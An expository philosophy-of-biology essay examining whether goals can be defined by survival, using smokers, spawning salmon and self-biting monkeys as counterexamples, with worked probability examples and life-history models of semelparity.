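# The "bad goals" problem: defining goals by survival when humans and animals act against it or without regard to it

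## Goals, functions and the appeal of defining them by survival

Survival-based accounts define a system's goals as the ends whose pursuit helps keep that system in existence. Philosophers of biology and agency researchers developed these accounts to explain how a bacterium or a plant can be trying to do something without having thoughts about the future. López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, describe goal-directedness as "viability-biased maintenance", roughly, activity that favours the conditions an organism needs to go on living. CLEA's *The Origins of Goal-Directedness*, the page of a research project in Brussels, calls survival the "primary, universal goal" and places more specific goals under it, such as a heart's goal of pumping oxygen around the body.

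Some behaviour fits these theories badly. People smoke for decades, often knowing that it may kill them. Pacific salmon swim up rivers to spawn and die soon afterwards. Captive monkeys under stress bite their own arms and legs, sometimes hard enough to wound themselves. Three claims, each plausible when taken alone, bring out the trouble:

1. A system's goals are the ends whose pursuit contributes to its persistence, meaning its continued existence.
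2. The smoker, the salmon and the monkey have goals in behaving as they do.
3. Pursuing those goals does not contribute to the persistence of the smoker, the salmon or the monkey.

Any two of these claims rule out the third. If goals must serve persistence and swimming upriver does not, then the salmon has no goal in the river, which is hard to believe of an animal that leaps at a waterfall repeatedly until it clears it. If the salmon does have a goal there, and pursuing it kills the salmon, then serving persistence cannot be what makes something a goal. Anyone who wants to keep both the definition and the salmon's goal has to argue that the swim does serve persistence, for instance the persistence of the salmon's line of descent.

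The second claim is stronger in some of the three cases than in others. A smoker who finds one shop shut walks on to the next, and this flexibility is about as good a sign of a goal as outward behaviour can give. A monkey that bites itself might be trying to calm down, or it might not be trying to do anything, just as a person whose leg bends from a cramp isn't trying to bend it. So a defender of the survival-based account could reasonably deny that the monkey has a goal, but would still need a different answer for the fish.

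### Goal-directed behaviour, function and norm

Behaviour is goal-directed when it is organised so that it tends to bring about a particular outcome, the goal. Someone who has lost their keys might check their coat, then the kitchen table, then the car. On another day they might look in different places, but in both cases they would stop when they found the keys.

A function is what a part or behaviour is for, as opposed to everything else it happens to do. A kitchen knife is for cutting, although it also reflects light and can hold down a sheet of paper. Tugby points out in *Teleology* (2024) that a knife has this function even if it never cuts anything. A single useful effect is also not enough to create a function. *Rethinking Biological Functions* gives the example of an office worker who goes to a pharmacy because of a headache, just before a bomb destroys the office. The headache saved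 the worker's life, but nobody would conclude that headaches are for avoiding bombs.

A norm is a standard by which a behaviour or part counts as succeeding or failing. An alarm clock set for six that rings at seven has failed, but a pebble that stops halfway down a hill has not, because no norm applies to it. The clock's norm comes from the owner who set it. Hill, Oderberg and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mistakes in action* that biological norms need no owner or intention. Their main example is blood clotting. Something has gone wrong when a clot forms too late to stop a bleed, or forms where none is needed and blocks an artery, even though blood has no intentions.

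Function and goal are closely related concepts. As Okasha notes in *Goal Attributions in Biology* (2022), it makes sense to ask what a stag's antlers are for but not what their goal is, because only activities and processes can have goals. For behaviour, function and goal usually coincide. Saying that attracting mates is the function of a bird's dance means practically the same as saying that it is the dance's goal.

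### From a theory of functions to a theory of goals

This overlap lets a theory of functions become a theory of goals. On the organizational account, a trait's function is its contribution to a self-maintaining organization that in turn maintains the trait. The heart pumps blood, the blood keeps the body alive, and the living body keeps the heart supplied. (Defenders of the account define "self-maintaining" by a technical condition, closure of constraints.) Tugby defends, on other grounds, the principle that something performs a function precisely when it contributes to a goal of the system that contains it. The obvious way to combine this principle with the organizational account is to say that self-maintenance is the goal. That step is a proposal rather than a deduction, and Tugby, who ascribes goals much more widely, does not take it. But Nahas and Sachs, in *What's at Stake in the Debate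 over Naturalizing Teleology?*, report a convergence among theorists of biological organization on the idea that systems which actively prevent their own dissolution "can be said to have survival as their goal".

Particular goals then follow from the general one. An owl's hunting helps the owl survive by getting it mice, so getting mice is the goal of hunting. Hunting also scares other birds out of the hedge, but that does nothing to keep the owl alive, so it is not a goal of hunting. As Nahas (2025) observes in *Organisms as Agents*, the organizational theory uses survival in two ways. It determines which things have goals, namely those that exist because of what they do, and what their goals are, namely to keep existing.

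Theorists disagree about how much room this leaves for other goals. According to *Functional Relations Between Biological Systems* (Holt 2020), the philosopher Peter McLaughlin's version makes persistence the only good and the only goal of a living system. The Brussels project allows many goals, ranked below survival. Allowing them does not solve the problem of the salmon, at least if each lower goal must serve the one above it, because spawning does not help the salmon survive.

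An animal's goal can differ from the function of its behavior, as Okasha shows with an example from the philosopher Larry Wright. Freshwater plankton move up and down in the water each day. Wright held that their goal is to keep the light around them roughly constant, which experimenters can check with artificial lamps, while the function of the movement is to keep their oxygen supply steady. Okasha thinks the benefit is more likely to be avoiding predators, but agrees that an animal can pursue one thing and benefit from another that merely accompanies it. As long as constant light and safety go together, a survival-based account can count constant light as a goal, because pursuing it helps the plankton survive. If a lamp is put in the wrong place, the same pursuit could lead them to their deaths. Light is then a proxy, a signal that an organism pursues in place of the benefit with which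 it was once correlated.

### Persistence and perseverance

The word "persistence" has two meanings in the literature on goals. In survival-based accounts, it means that a system continues to exist. In cybernetics, the study of control and feedback, and in theories descended from it, the word means that a system returns to its course after a disturbance. Perseverance is a clearer name for this second meaning. The philosopher Ernest Nagel paired it with plasticity, the ability to reach the same end by different routes or from different starting points. The biologist Daniel McShea, whose definition Nahas and Sachs quote, measures perseverance by how much more likely than chance an entity is to move towards its goal rather than away from it after a disturbance.

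"Persistence" can mean persevering or continuing to exist, and something can do one without the other. A salmon that tries the same stretch of river again after a strong current sweeps it back is persevering, but it will be dead within weeks. A granite boulder may last for millions of years without persevering in anything. Readers therefore need to check which meaning an author intends by saying that goal-directed systems "show persistence". A smoker who starts again after every attempt to quit is good evidence for the statement if it is about perseverance, but a counterexample if it is about survival.

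### Why philosophers wanted a survival-based account

Much of the appeal of defining goals by survival is that an organism can survive without a mind. The most familiar view takes goals to be mental. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026), for example, treats them as mental representations that control rational behaviour and combine with one another, so that a person who wants to run the Boston marathon and avoid injury can form the joint goal of running it uninjured. This view can readily explain smoking, since a person can represent and pursue an end that will harm them. But Nagel objected, in Okasha's retelling, that it makes no sense of goals in organisms that cannot have intentions or beliefs, or in processes such as a tadpole's development into a frog. Bacteria and tadpoles do keep themselves alive, so a survival-based account can apply to them.

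Defining goals by survival also doesn't require a designer. A hammer or a thermostat gets its purpose from whoever made it or uses it. According to López-Díaz and Gershenson, an organism's purpose is instead internal, because each part's work helps maintain the whole that the part needs to keep working.

An older worry about goals is that they seem to require causes that lie in the future. The biologist Ernst Mayr gave arrival at the home stream as the goal of a salmon's migration, but the arrival cannot cause the migration, because it has not happened when the fish sets out. On a survival-based account, every cause comes before its effect. An owl is alive tonight partly because it caught mice last week, and the mice it catches tonight will feed the muscles it hunts with tomorrow. This answers the worry, but it gives no reason to prefer survival to rival accounts, which can answer it too.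 Mayr proposed that a genetic programme, present from the start, guides the fish. Heylighen (2022), in *The Meaning and Origin of Goal-Directedness*, treats a goal as a state towards which a system's dynamics carry it, and also does without designers, vital forces, conscious intention and backward causation.

Survival has a better claim to be special as a way of determining whose goal something is. A thermostat holds a room at twenty degrees, but the goal belongs to the people in the room. Nahas traces several criticisms of the cybernetic theory to its description of behaviour that homes in on a goal without identifying the agent whose goal it is. In a self-maintaining system, the thing that acts also depends on that action for its existence, which gives a principled reason to say that the goal is its own.

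The remaining attraction of a survival-based account is that it allows for failure. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal directedness*, require any explanation in terms of goals to leave open the possibility that the system doesn't achieve them. Bedau argues in *Goal-directed systems and the good* that a theory that defines goals by perseverance alone has difficulty meeting this condition. A marble in a bowl returns to the bottom whenever something disturbs it, but nobody thinks it has a goal. Worse, if a faulty system reliably settled on the wrong state, that state would count as its goal. The kidneys and muscles of a mammal keep its blood at about 90 per cent water. If disease made them hold it just as steadily at a lethal level, that level would be their new goal under a perseverance theory, whereas a survival-based theory would class the change as a malfunction, which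 is surely right.

It is unclear whether survival supplies a norm. Nahas reports an objection by the philosopher Luca Corti that the fact that an organism will cease to exist unless its heart pumps does not show that the heart ought to pump, unless the organism's existence is already worth something. Bedau illustrates the same difficulty with the whirlpool in a draining bath. A steady flow of water keeps the whirlpool going, but the water is not good for it, because a whirlpool has no interests to promote. Holt accordingly argues that McLaughlin's theory rests on a value judgement. This objection matters for the three claims because, if the goodness of survival is an extra premise, the biological facts alone do not show that survival is the only thing an organism's behaviour could be for, and adding reproduction or relief from distress does not contradict those facts.

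### Bad goals and neutral goals

A bad goal is one whose pursuit lowers the system's chance of persisting. "Bad" carries no moral judgement here; spawning is a bad goal in this sense for an individual salmon. Written out, an end G is a bad goal for a system S when

P(S persists | S pursues G) < P(S persists | S does not pursue G).

The comparison needs a time span and an alternative. Smoking one cigarette barely changes a person's chance of living through the afternoon, but smoking for thirty years greatly lowers their chance of reaching eighty. For the salmon, the natural alternative is to stay at sea, where it would still die, but later.

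Survival-based accounts allow for failure, but that does not help them explain bad goals, where the harm comes from success. An owl that misses a mouse has failed at something that would have helped it. A hawk may kill an owl that is out hunting, but hunting is still, on the whole, what keeps owls alive. The smoker who gets the cigarette and the salmon that reaches the spawning ground have done exactly what they were trying to do, yet if survival sets the norm, they have gone wrong. Hill and colleagues, who start from survival, focus on goals such as finding food and fighting infection, but they concede that not every goal helps extend the organism's life, and give self-sacrifice as the example. They suggest that one might appeal to the survival of the colony instead.

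A neutral goal is one whose pursuit makes no difference to the system's persistence, so the two probabilities are equal. A person who spends an evening on a jigsaw puzzle is pursuing a goal, but finishing it will probably not affect how long they live. Much of animal play looks similar, though biologists may yet find that it pays off later in life. Neutral goals also contradict the first claim, since they contribute nothing to persistence, but they are easier to accommodate. A defender could loosen the definition so that a goal need only do no harm, which would admit the jigsaw but still exclude the cigarette. Survival would then no longer distinguish goals from the many other harmless effects a system has, such as warming the chair while doing the puzzle.

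## How a survival-based definition assigns goals, and where it fails

The most detailed survival-based account began as a theory of functions. In *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions*, Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009) wanted a
statement of function, such as "the heart is for pumping blood", to help explain why hearts exist and also to describe something hearts do for the body now. Theories based on natural selection explain why hearts exist, but they make a heart's function depend entirely on what hearts did for its owner's ancestors. Theories based only on present effects describe what hearts do now but don't explain why hearts exist, and in Mossio and colleagues' view they also count far too many effects as functions. The organizational account bases functions on a part's present effects that help keep that same part in existence.

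### From self-maintenance to functions

A candle flame is a simple self-maintaining system. Its heat keeps the temperature high enough for combustion, vaporizes more wax, and creates air currents that bring in oxygen and carry away waste gases. Somebody has to supply the candle, but the flame would go out if it stopped doing these things. Mossio and colleagues call this circular dependence "organizational closure."

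Later versions of the account describe the circle in terms of constraints. A constraint is a structure that enables or channels a process and stays unchanged while the process runs, as a pipe does while water flows through it. *Organizational normativity and teleology* (Corti, 2023) uses the standard example of an enzyme, which speeds up a reaction in a cell and is left intact. Enzymes eventually wear out, and to make new ones the cell needs ribosomes, which assemble proteins, and messenger RNA, which carries the instructions. These are also constraints that the cell has to make. A system has closure of constraints, as Bich (2024) defines it in *Organisational teleology 2.0*, when each constraint depends on another in the system for its production or upkeep, and that other constraint depends on the first, either directly or through a chain of others.

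For the parts of a system to have functions, the system needs closure and also what Mossio and colleagues call differentiation, which means that its parts contribute to it in different ways. A cell, for example, makes a membrane that keeps its chemicals concentrated and DNA that acts as a template for proteins. The many chemicals in a flame have no functions because they all contribute to a single pattern, and what one does for the flame can't be separated from what another does. Mossio and colleagues also imagine a molecule that only produces copies of itself. Its parts have no functions. If some of the copies began producing a different molecule, which formed a membrane around the rest and held in the raw materials, then both kinds of molecule would have functions.

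On their definition, a trait has a function if and only if it meets three conditions:

1. **Contribution:** the trait helps to maintain the organization of the system.
2. **Production:** that organization helps to produce and maintain the trait.
3. **Differentiation:** the system makes several structures that contribute to its maintenance in different ways.

A heart meets all the conditions. Oxygen helps keep an animal alive, but the animal does not make it, so Mossio and colleagues call oxygen useful but say it has no function. A heart that has stopped pumping properly still meets the production condition but fails the contribution condition, so they call it dysfunctional.

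A trait can contribute to survival without being essential to it. Blind people survive, but eyes still have the function of detecting light, because many other activities of sighted people depend on vision. Mossio and colleagues say that humans have several possible "regimes of self-maintenance", or ways of staying alive, and that someone who loses their sight has to shift to a different one. Traits can also gain functions in this way. The nose warms and moistens air, and in people who wear glasses it also has the function of holding up the glasses.

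### From functions to the goal of a living system

Mossio and Bich (2014), in *What makes biological organisation teleological?*, extend this theory from the functions of parts to the goal of the whole. Some effects of an organism's activity maintain the conditions it needs in order to exist. The organism therefore exists partly because of what its activity brings about. Explaining something by its goal means explaining it by what it brings about, so Mossio and Bich conclude that those conditions of existence are the organism's goal.

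The conclusion covers only conditions that the organism influences. An oak needs sunlight, but it does nothing to keep the sun shining, so sunshine is not one of its goals. It regulates how much water its leaves lose, so keeping enough water in them could be part of its goal. Mossio and Bich write that an organism's goal and its existence are "one and the same thing". A knife, by contrast, is for cutting, not for keeping itself in existence.

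Mossio and Bich also hold that a causal cycle has a goal only if the system as a whole helps determine its own dynamics. Organisms do this by producing the constraints that their processes need. In the water cycle, outside conditions such as the sun's heat and the slope of the land seem to determine what happens at each stage, so the cycle would not qualify.

If this argument works, it shows that every organism has staying in existence as a goal, but not that organisms have no other goals or that all their other goals must serve this one. Mossio and Bich say only that biological organization is "first and foremost" oriented toward an end. We need an extra premise to conclude that a system's goals are the ends whose pursuit contributes to its persistence, and bad goals cast doubt on that premise. A salmon could have survival as its goal for most of its life and a different goal when it heads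 upriver to spawn.

### Goals as attractors

Heylighen reaches a similar view from the mathematics of dynamical systems. An attractor is a state, or a repeating pattern of states, that a system settles into and leaves only if something disturbs it. Its basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which the system ends up there. Heylighen identifies goals with attractors that are far from equilibrium, which last only while energy flows through the system. This excludes the marble in the bowl, which needs no energy to stay put.

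Busseniers, Veloz and Heylighen (2021), in *Goal Directedness, Chemical Organizations, and Cybernetic Mechanisms*, illustrate the idea with small networks of chemical reactions. In the simplest of them, a substance arrives at a constant rate k₁ and breaks down at a rate proportional to the amount present, a:

da/dt = k₁ − k₂a

The amount settles at a = k₁/k₂, where the substance arrives as fast as it breaks down. If k₁ is 10 and k₂ is 2, it settles at 5. If someone raises it to 8, the substance breaks down at a rate of 16 but arrives at a rate of only 10, so the amount falls back towards 5. If someone lowers it to 2, it rises again. Busseniers and colleagues treat this stable level as an elementary goal. Changing the rates changes the level (with k₁ at 4 it would be 2), but the system still moves towards a stable level.

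They link attractors to survival through Chemical Organization Theory, a mathematical theory of which reaction networks can sustain themselves. A set of substances is an organization if it is closed and self-maintaining. "Closed" means only that reactions among the substances produce nothing outside the set, which differs from what Mossio and colleagues mean by closure. "Self-maintaining" means that all the reactions can run at rates that replace whatever they use up. Suppose two units of substance a make one unit of b, and one unit of b turns back into one unit of a. This pair is closed but not self-maintaining, because each cycle turns two units of a into one.

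Busseniers and colleagues cite a theorem that the substances present at any fixed point of the dynamics form an organization. But *Synergy and Complementarity* (2026) notes that an organization need not contain an attractor for a given set of reaction rates. A set of substances that forms an organization could therefore persist, but whether it does depends on the rates.

Another of their examples brings out why an attractor theory needs to mention survival at all. A substance makes copies of itself with the help of a catalyst, present in amount c, and also breaks down:

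da/dt = (k₁c − k₂)a

The substance multiplies when c is greater than k₂/k₁ and dwindles to nothing when c is smaller. In the second case, any amount added later also dwindles to nothing, so zero is an attractor. If every attractor were a goal, this system's goal would be its own disappearance.

Heylighen's restriction to states far from equilibrium rules out many dead ends of this kind, because a dead organism no longer keeps energy flowing through itself. But it doesn't rule out harmful patterns in living things. A heavy drinker who returns to the same daily intake after every interruption is as far from equilibrium as anyone else. CLEA's *A Research Story*, which describes the Brussels project that Heylighen and Veloz work on, adds the stronger condition that only resilient organizations are goal-directed. These organizations have to act to maintain themselves, and they succeed even when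 something disturbs them. Convection cells, the rolling currents that form in a liquid heated from below, don't meet this condition, because a small drop in the temperature difference can destroy them.

If the attractor theorists drop the survival condition, they can say that the drinker has a goal, but they then need another way to exclude flames and hurricanes, which also show stable or recurrent behaviour, as López-Díaz and Gershenson point out. If they keep the condition and apply it to each goal separately, they can't count the drinker's goal as a goal. Busseniers and colleagues seem to want both the survival condition and goals like the drinker's. They call self-maintenance the implicit goal of living systems but concede that systems sometimes have goals that "go against or are independent of their survival", and add only that a system's goals usually come to support one another. Barandiaran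 and Rama also treat goals as attractors, but attractors of behaviour, which leaves room for self-sustaining habits.

Bich rejects attractors as goals because an attractor is an effect of a process and does not help cause it, whereas an organism's maintenance is both an effect and a cause of what the organism does. Veloz's *Goals as Emergent Autopoietic Processes* (2021) partly meets this objection. Veloz treats being alive as a goal that lies in the processes by which a system keeps rebuilding itself, so reaching any single state would not achieve it.

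### A worked example

Take an animal that has stored enough food for most of the winter. If it does nothing more, it has a 0.80 chance of surviving the season. For any behaviour, let D be the animal's chance of surviving with the behaviour minus its chance without it:

D = P(survives | behaviour) − P(survives | no behaviour)

The simplest survival-based rule is that a behaviour has a goal only if D is greater than zero, and that the goal is whichever effect of the behaviour accounts for the improvement. With some invented numbers, the rule gives these results:

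| Behaviour | Chance with it | Chance without it | D | Does it have a goal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 0.90 | 0.80 | +0.10 | Yes |
| Self-biting | 0.75 | 0.80 | −0.05 | No |
| Play | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 | No |

Out of 100 such animals, foraging saves ten, self-biting kills five, and play doesn't affect how many survive. Self-biting fits the definition of a bad goal, and play fits that of a neutral goal. So if the animals really are pursuing something when they bite themselves or play, the rule fails to identify it.

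The two probabilities have to describe the same animal in the same circumstances. Animals under stress may bite themselves more often, and stress may also kill them in other ways, so comparing biters with non-biters could make self-biting look more dangerous than it is. A fair comparison would hold the stress fixed and change only the biting.

Finding the goal of foraging takes another comparison. Foraging gets the animal seeds, but it also burns fat and exposes the animal to hawks. Suppose the seeds add 0.14 to its chance of survival and the other effects subtract 0.04, for a net gain of 0.10. If all the seeds were empty husks, foraging would no longer help. Under the rule, getting seeds is therefore the goal, and burning fat and being exposed to hawks are harmful side effects.

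The rule is cruder than the organizational account. A blind person with good support might be as likely to survive as a sighted person, which would put D for seeing close to zero. Mossio and colleagues would still say that eyes have a function in the sighted person's way of life. A defender could similarly argue that a playful animal has a different organization from one that never plays. But then almost any settled activity could qualify, since an animal's life would be organized differently without it. Routine self-biting would qualify too, and contributing to the animal's organization would then have little to do with keeping it alive.

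### Missing goals, wrong goals and goals mistaken for errors

A survival-based definition can fail to assign a goal where there is one. When a ball rolls under the sofa, a dog might try to reach it with a paw, then go round to the other side, then bark for help. It stops when it has the ball. All this may make no difference to how long the dog lives, and in that case the definition assigns the dog no goal. This is probably the easiest failure to accept, because a defender can say that the theory covers only some goals. The theory would then describe one kind of goal rather than define goals in general.

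The definition can also assign the wrong goal. Suppose a man walks two miles to the pub every evening. The beer slightly shortens his life, but the walk lengthens it by more, so D for the whole outing is positive. The gain comes from exercise, so the rule makes exercise the goal. Yet he takes the bus when it rains and stays at home when the pub is closed. His goal is the beer and the company, and the exercise is a side effect. This failure is harder to notice than a missing goal, because the rule does assign a goal and the behaviour does help the man survive.

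In other cases the definition treats a real goal as an error. A prisoner on hunger strike refuses food to win a concession from the authorities. This lowers the prisoner's chance of survival, so if survival sets the norm, something has gone wrong with the prisoner's eating. A patient whose illness makes swallowing impossible also goes without food. But the patient is trying to eat and will accept a feeding tube if a doctor offers one, whereas the prisoner is succeeding at not eating and may pull the tube out. A theory that classifies both as failures to eat leaves out this difference, which someone would need to know to predict what either will do next.

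This last failure looks worse if Corti is right that no norm follows from what an organism needs to exist. Corti suggests that defenders of the organizational account might do better to stipulate the connection between needs and norms. If they did, calling the hunger strike an error would reflect a decision about how to use the word "norm", and the prisoner would have no reason to accept it.

It is less clear which failure self-biting illustrates. Mossio and colleagues distinguish dysfunctions from irrelevant effects, which contribute nothing to the system's maintenance but do not stop a trait from doing its job. A monkey that bites its arm can still chew, so the biting is an irrelevant effect of its jaws and has no goal. It would count as part of a dysfunction only if some other system, such as the one that regulates the monkey's stress response, had malfunctioned.

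### Does it matter that the behaviour usually helps?

A defender of the definition could first reply that pursuing a goal only has to help survival usually, not every time. This is clearly right for owls, since hunting usually helps them survive even though hawks sometimes catch them while they hunt. The defender might say the same of whatever causes self-biting.

If a survival-based definition makes escape the goal of a hare's running, it does so because running helps the hare survive on average, even though it usually does slight harm. Suppose a hare runs whenever it hears a rustle. In 99 cases out of 100 there is no fox, and running uses a little energy, which lowers the hare's chance of survival by, say, 0.0001. In the remaining case there is a fox, and running raises that chance by 0.05. Over the hundred rustles, the net gain is about 0.04.

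Appealing to averages doesn't help with the worked example, because D is already an average. The 0.75 for self-biting covers both the days when biting does no damage and the days when a wound becomes infected. To get a better figure, a defender would have to average over a wider class of behaviour, such as biting in general. That class has a high positive D, because monkeys bite to eat and to defend themselves. The definition would then assign self-biting a goal where it previously assigned none, but the goal would be getting food or driving off attackers, and a monkey alone in a cage biting its own arm is doing neither.

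Survival doesn't determine how wide the class should be. "Biting", "biting oneself" and "biting oneself when caged" all accurately describe what the monkey does, and D could be different for each. Choosing the description that matches what the monkey is trying to do requires already knowing its goal.

The reply also fits badly with the organizational account. Mossio and colleagues say that how often a trait contributes to self-maintenance is irrelevant to whether the contribution is a function. The philosopher Christopher Boorse proposes that the line between having a function and merely performing one is vague and depends on how often or consistently the trait performs it. Mossio and colleagues reject this because it doesn't match how scientists and ordinary speakers talk about functions. So a defender who relies on what usually helps has to take the idea from a rival theory.

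### Does it help in normal conditions?

A more promising reply is that a behaviour's goal depends on its effects in normal conditions, which don't include cages for monkeys or artificial lamps for plankton. This works well for the plankton, since constant light could still be their goal even when a lamp leads them to their deaths.

The philosophers John Bigelow and Robert Pargetter proposed a survival-based theory of functions. As Mossio and colleagues describe it, a trait has a function when it gives its owner a propensity to survive in the owner's natural habitat, whether or not it ever saves the owner's life. McLaughlin objected that this counts far too many effects as functions, because nearly any effect of a trait would improve the animal's chances at least slightly in some conceivable situation in its natural habitat. A monkey with its arm trapped under a fallen tree might free itself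 by biting through the arm. On a propensity theory, escaping from fallen trees could then be a function of self-biting, even for a monkey that has never been near a fallen tree.

A defender could avoid this by counting only common conditions, but would have to say when they must be common. If they must be common now, the cage is normal for a monkey born in a laboratory, and self-biting still does not help it survive. If they must have been common in the species' past, this probably explains why monkeys have a tendency that harms them in captivity. But the goal then depends on history, and Mossio and colleagues developed their theory so that functions would depend on what a trait does now. They hold that a trait that has stopped making its old contribution no longer has its old function. They also say that a system maintains itself only relative to a particular environment, so it is hard for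 them to set aside the monkey's actual environment. Calling conditions normal because the behaviour helps in them would be circular, since any behaviour helps in the conditions where it helps.

This reply does not cover some bad goals. A salmon that dies after spawning does so under normal conditions, and it is hard to say what normal conditions would be for a prisoner on hunger strike.

### Does only the whole organism have the goal?

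Bich suggests a different solution. Earlier theories mostly asked what individual traits are for, while the organizational account of goals starts with the whole system. Bich draws on the philosopher Hans Jonas's distinction between having a purpose and serving one. A mechanism that keeps body temperature steady serves a purpose that belongs to the animal. A defender could therefore say that survival is the monkey's goal and that self-biting, like any other single behaviour, has no goal of its own to explain.

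Making survival the only goal removes the contradiction, but then goals no longer explain particular actions. An owl would have the same goal whether it was hunting, sleeping or feeding its chicks, so that goal can't explain why it just turned left. The owl turned to catch a mouse on its left, and catching that mouse is the kind of goal the theory now excludes.

Bich identifies a related weakness in the version he and Mossio published, which treats a goal as either achieved or not, depending only on whether the system is alive. In the worked example, 75 of every 100 animals that bite themselves live through the winter. Under this version, those 75 have succeeded completely, and the biting was not a mistake. Bich accepts that this version cannot account for mistakes, and that one can use it to identify threats only after they have destroyed the system.

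His remedy is to add regulatory control. Cells do not run all their processes all the time. They make more ATP, the molecule that supplies them with energy, when they are running low on it, and they divide only at certain moments. This requires a further kind of constraint, which adjusts other constraints in response to conditions inside or outside the cell. A kinase, for instance, is an enzyme that can switch other enzymes on or off when a particular signal is present. In whole animals, such control mechanisms set what Bich calls agendas, such as feeding, rest, growth and reproduction, and prioritize the activities that each one requires.

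The revised theory can distinguish the hunting owl from the sleeping owl, because different agendas are in force. It also allows for mistakes, since an animal that selects between courses of action can select a bad one. It does not help much with bad goals. Control counts as regulatory, in Bich's sense, only if it contributes to maintaining the system, so whatever sets off a monkey's self-biting is either not regulation at all or regulation that has made a mistake. The monkey ends up with no goal or with an error, as it did under the simple rule. (Reproduction is an odd item on Bich's list for the same reason, because it often does nothing to maintain the parent.)

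Regulatory control does offer a way to investigate particular goals. A researcher could record what starts a behaviour, what the animal does when something blocks it, and what ends it. These observations would show that an owl hunts until it has eaten enough, and they might show that a monkey bites itself until its arousal drops. The researcher could make them without knowing whether either behaviour helps the animal survive. Survival would matter only afterwards, as a reason to count the owl's result as a goal but not the monkey's.

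## Salmon that die after spawning: counting the lineage as what persists

Spawning salmon are hard for a survival-based account to dismiss, because a healthy salmon in its normal habitat dies from doing what it set out to do. A sockeye salmon stops eating when it enters fresh water, and from then on it lives off its own body. Hendry and Berg, in *Secondary sexual characters, energy use, senescence, and the cost of reproduction*, caught sockeye bound for Pick Creek, an Alaskan stream 98 kilometres from the sea, and measured what their bodies contained, leaving out the eggs and testes:

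| Stage | Fat | Protein | Energy (kJ per gram) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entering fresh water | 6.7% | 20.6% | 6.6 |
| Starting to spawn | 1.6% | 18.0% | 4.5 |
| Dead | 0.1% | 14.4% | 2.9 |

The fish seem to have used the fat mainly for the journey and the eggs. The females' ovaries grew by 87 per cent between river entry and spawning, although the fish ate nothing. In all, reproduction used 74.1 per cent of the females' energy and 66.1 per cent of the males', which is more than biologists usually find in related species that spawn several times.

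Hunger is only part of what kills them. *Reproductive Suicide* (Gems, Kern and colleagues, 2021) describes how hormones from the growing testes and ovaries raise the level of corticosteroids, a group of stress hormones that includes cortisol. Corticosteroids free up energy for spawning but also weaken the immune system. The liver, kidneys, heart and gut deteriorate, and the fish dies a week or two after spawning. It is less certain how much of this is due to cortisol. *Scope of the cortisol stress response in Chinook salmon during maturation* (2022) says cortisol may be linked to death after spawning, and that fish with extremely high cortisol are more likely to die before they spawn.

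Preventing salmon from maturing lets them live longer, as we would expect if maturing kills them. Gems and colleagues report that castration raised salmon's maximum lifespan from 4.8 to 8.5 years. These figures describe the longest-lived fish, so they don't measure the average gain, but they show that a salmon's body can last far longer than it normally does. Castration removes both the swim upriver and the hormones, so the experiment measures the whole effect of becoming a breeding adult on lifespan. A mature salmon that somehow stayed at sea might gain much less.

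Some other animals also die after breeding. Males of the brown antechinus, a mouse-like Australian marsupial, stop eating in the breeding season, mate for up to eight hours at a time, and mostly die within three weeks of maturing. Death need not be the goal for any of these animals. Gems and colleagues describe a nematode worm whose gut wastes away while it makes yolk that its young eat. They distinguish the transfer of resources, which helps the worm reproduce, from the wasting, which is a harmful side effect. A salmon's death may likewise be a side effect of its effort to spawn.

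### What swimming upriver did for the salmon's ancestors

The obvious repair is to count the salmon's line of descent, rather than the salmon, as what persists. Spawning kills the fish, but without spawning there would be no more fish. The selected-effects account, on which a trait's function is the effect for which natural selection favoured it in the past, gives this idea a precise form. Millikan (1989), in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, offers a rough definition on which an item has a function F if it meets one of two conditions:

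1. **Copying:** the item is a copy of earlier items that did F, partly because of the features it copies, and it exists because they did F.
2. **Derivation:** the item comes from something else that has F as its function and that normally does F by producing items like this one.

The first condition covers instincts. Salmon that swam upriver in the past laid their eggs in gravel where some of the young survived, and the young inherited the tendency to swim upriver. A salmon swims upriver today partly because its ancestors' journeys ended in spawning, so the journey is for spawning, regardless of how long the salmon itself lives.

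The account also works well for goals that are never reached. Capraru, in *Teleological functional explanations*, repeats Millikan's example of sperm, which exist to fertilise eggs although most never do. A salmon that a bear catches halfway up the river still had the goal of spawning, because that goal depends on what its ancestors' swimming achieved.

### When dying leaves more descendants

Natural selection can favour an animal that dies after breeding, though this may seem odd. In 1954 the ecologist Lamont Cole calculated that a plant that dies after one season can multiply as fast as one that lives for ever if it produces just one more seed. In 1973 Eric Charnov and William Schaffer pointed out that this assumes young survive as well as adults do. When the two survival rates differ, the number of extra seeds needed depends on their ratio.

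Suppose an egg has a chance c of becoming a breeding adult. One fish lays B₁ eggs and dies. Another holds back some of its energy, lays only B₂ eggs, and has a chance P of living to breed again. If a surviving parent counts as one successor, then

successors of the fish that dies = B₁c

successors of the fish that holds back = B₂c + P

Dying leaves more successors than holding back when B₁ − B₂ is greater than P/c. Here B₁ and B₂ are the numbers of eggs laid by a fish that dies and one that holds back, P is the chance that the second fish survives, and c is the average number of successors per egg. Suppose c is 0.00025 and P is 0.05. A fish that dies after laying 4,000 eggs leaves 4,000 × 0.00025 = 1.00 successors. A fish that holds back and lays 3,700 leaves 0.925 from its eggs, and its own chance of survival adds 0.05, for a total of 0.975. That chance adds as much as 0.05/0.00025 = 200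 eggs would, but holding back means laying 300 fewer. If the chance were 0.10, holding back would leave more successors, 1.025 to 1.00.

With the original figures, laying the full 4,000 eggs lowers the fish's chance of surviving by 0.05 but raises its expected number of successors by 0.025. Laying them all is therefore a bad goal if the system is the fish, but not if it is the lineage.

The model treats an old fish as equal to a new adult, though the old fish might be larger and lay more eggs, and could breed again sooner than its young could. It also keeps both survival rates fixed, although eggs do worse in a crowded stream, and it ignores males. One of these simplifications is easy to check. If the fish that holds back lays 3,700 eggs every time it breeds, its expected number of successors over its whole life is 0.925/0.95, or about 0.974, which is still lower than for the fish that dies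 after spawning.

The strategy that leaves the most successors on average may not have the best chance of leaving any. If each egg's fate is independent of the others', the fish that dies has a 0.632 chance of leaving at least one successor. The fish that holds back has a 0.623 chance of leaving one or surviving itself, so dying does better on both measures. But if the fish that holds back had a 0.073 chance of surviving, dying would still leave more successors on average (1.00 versus 0.998), while holding back would give the lineage a slightly better chance of continuing (0.6325 versus 0.6322).

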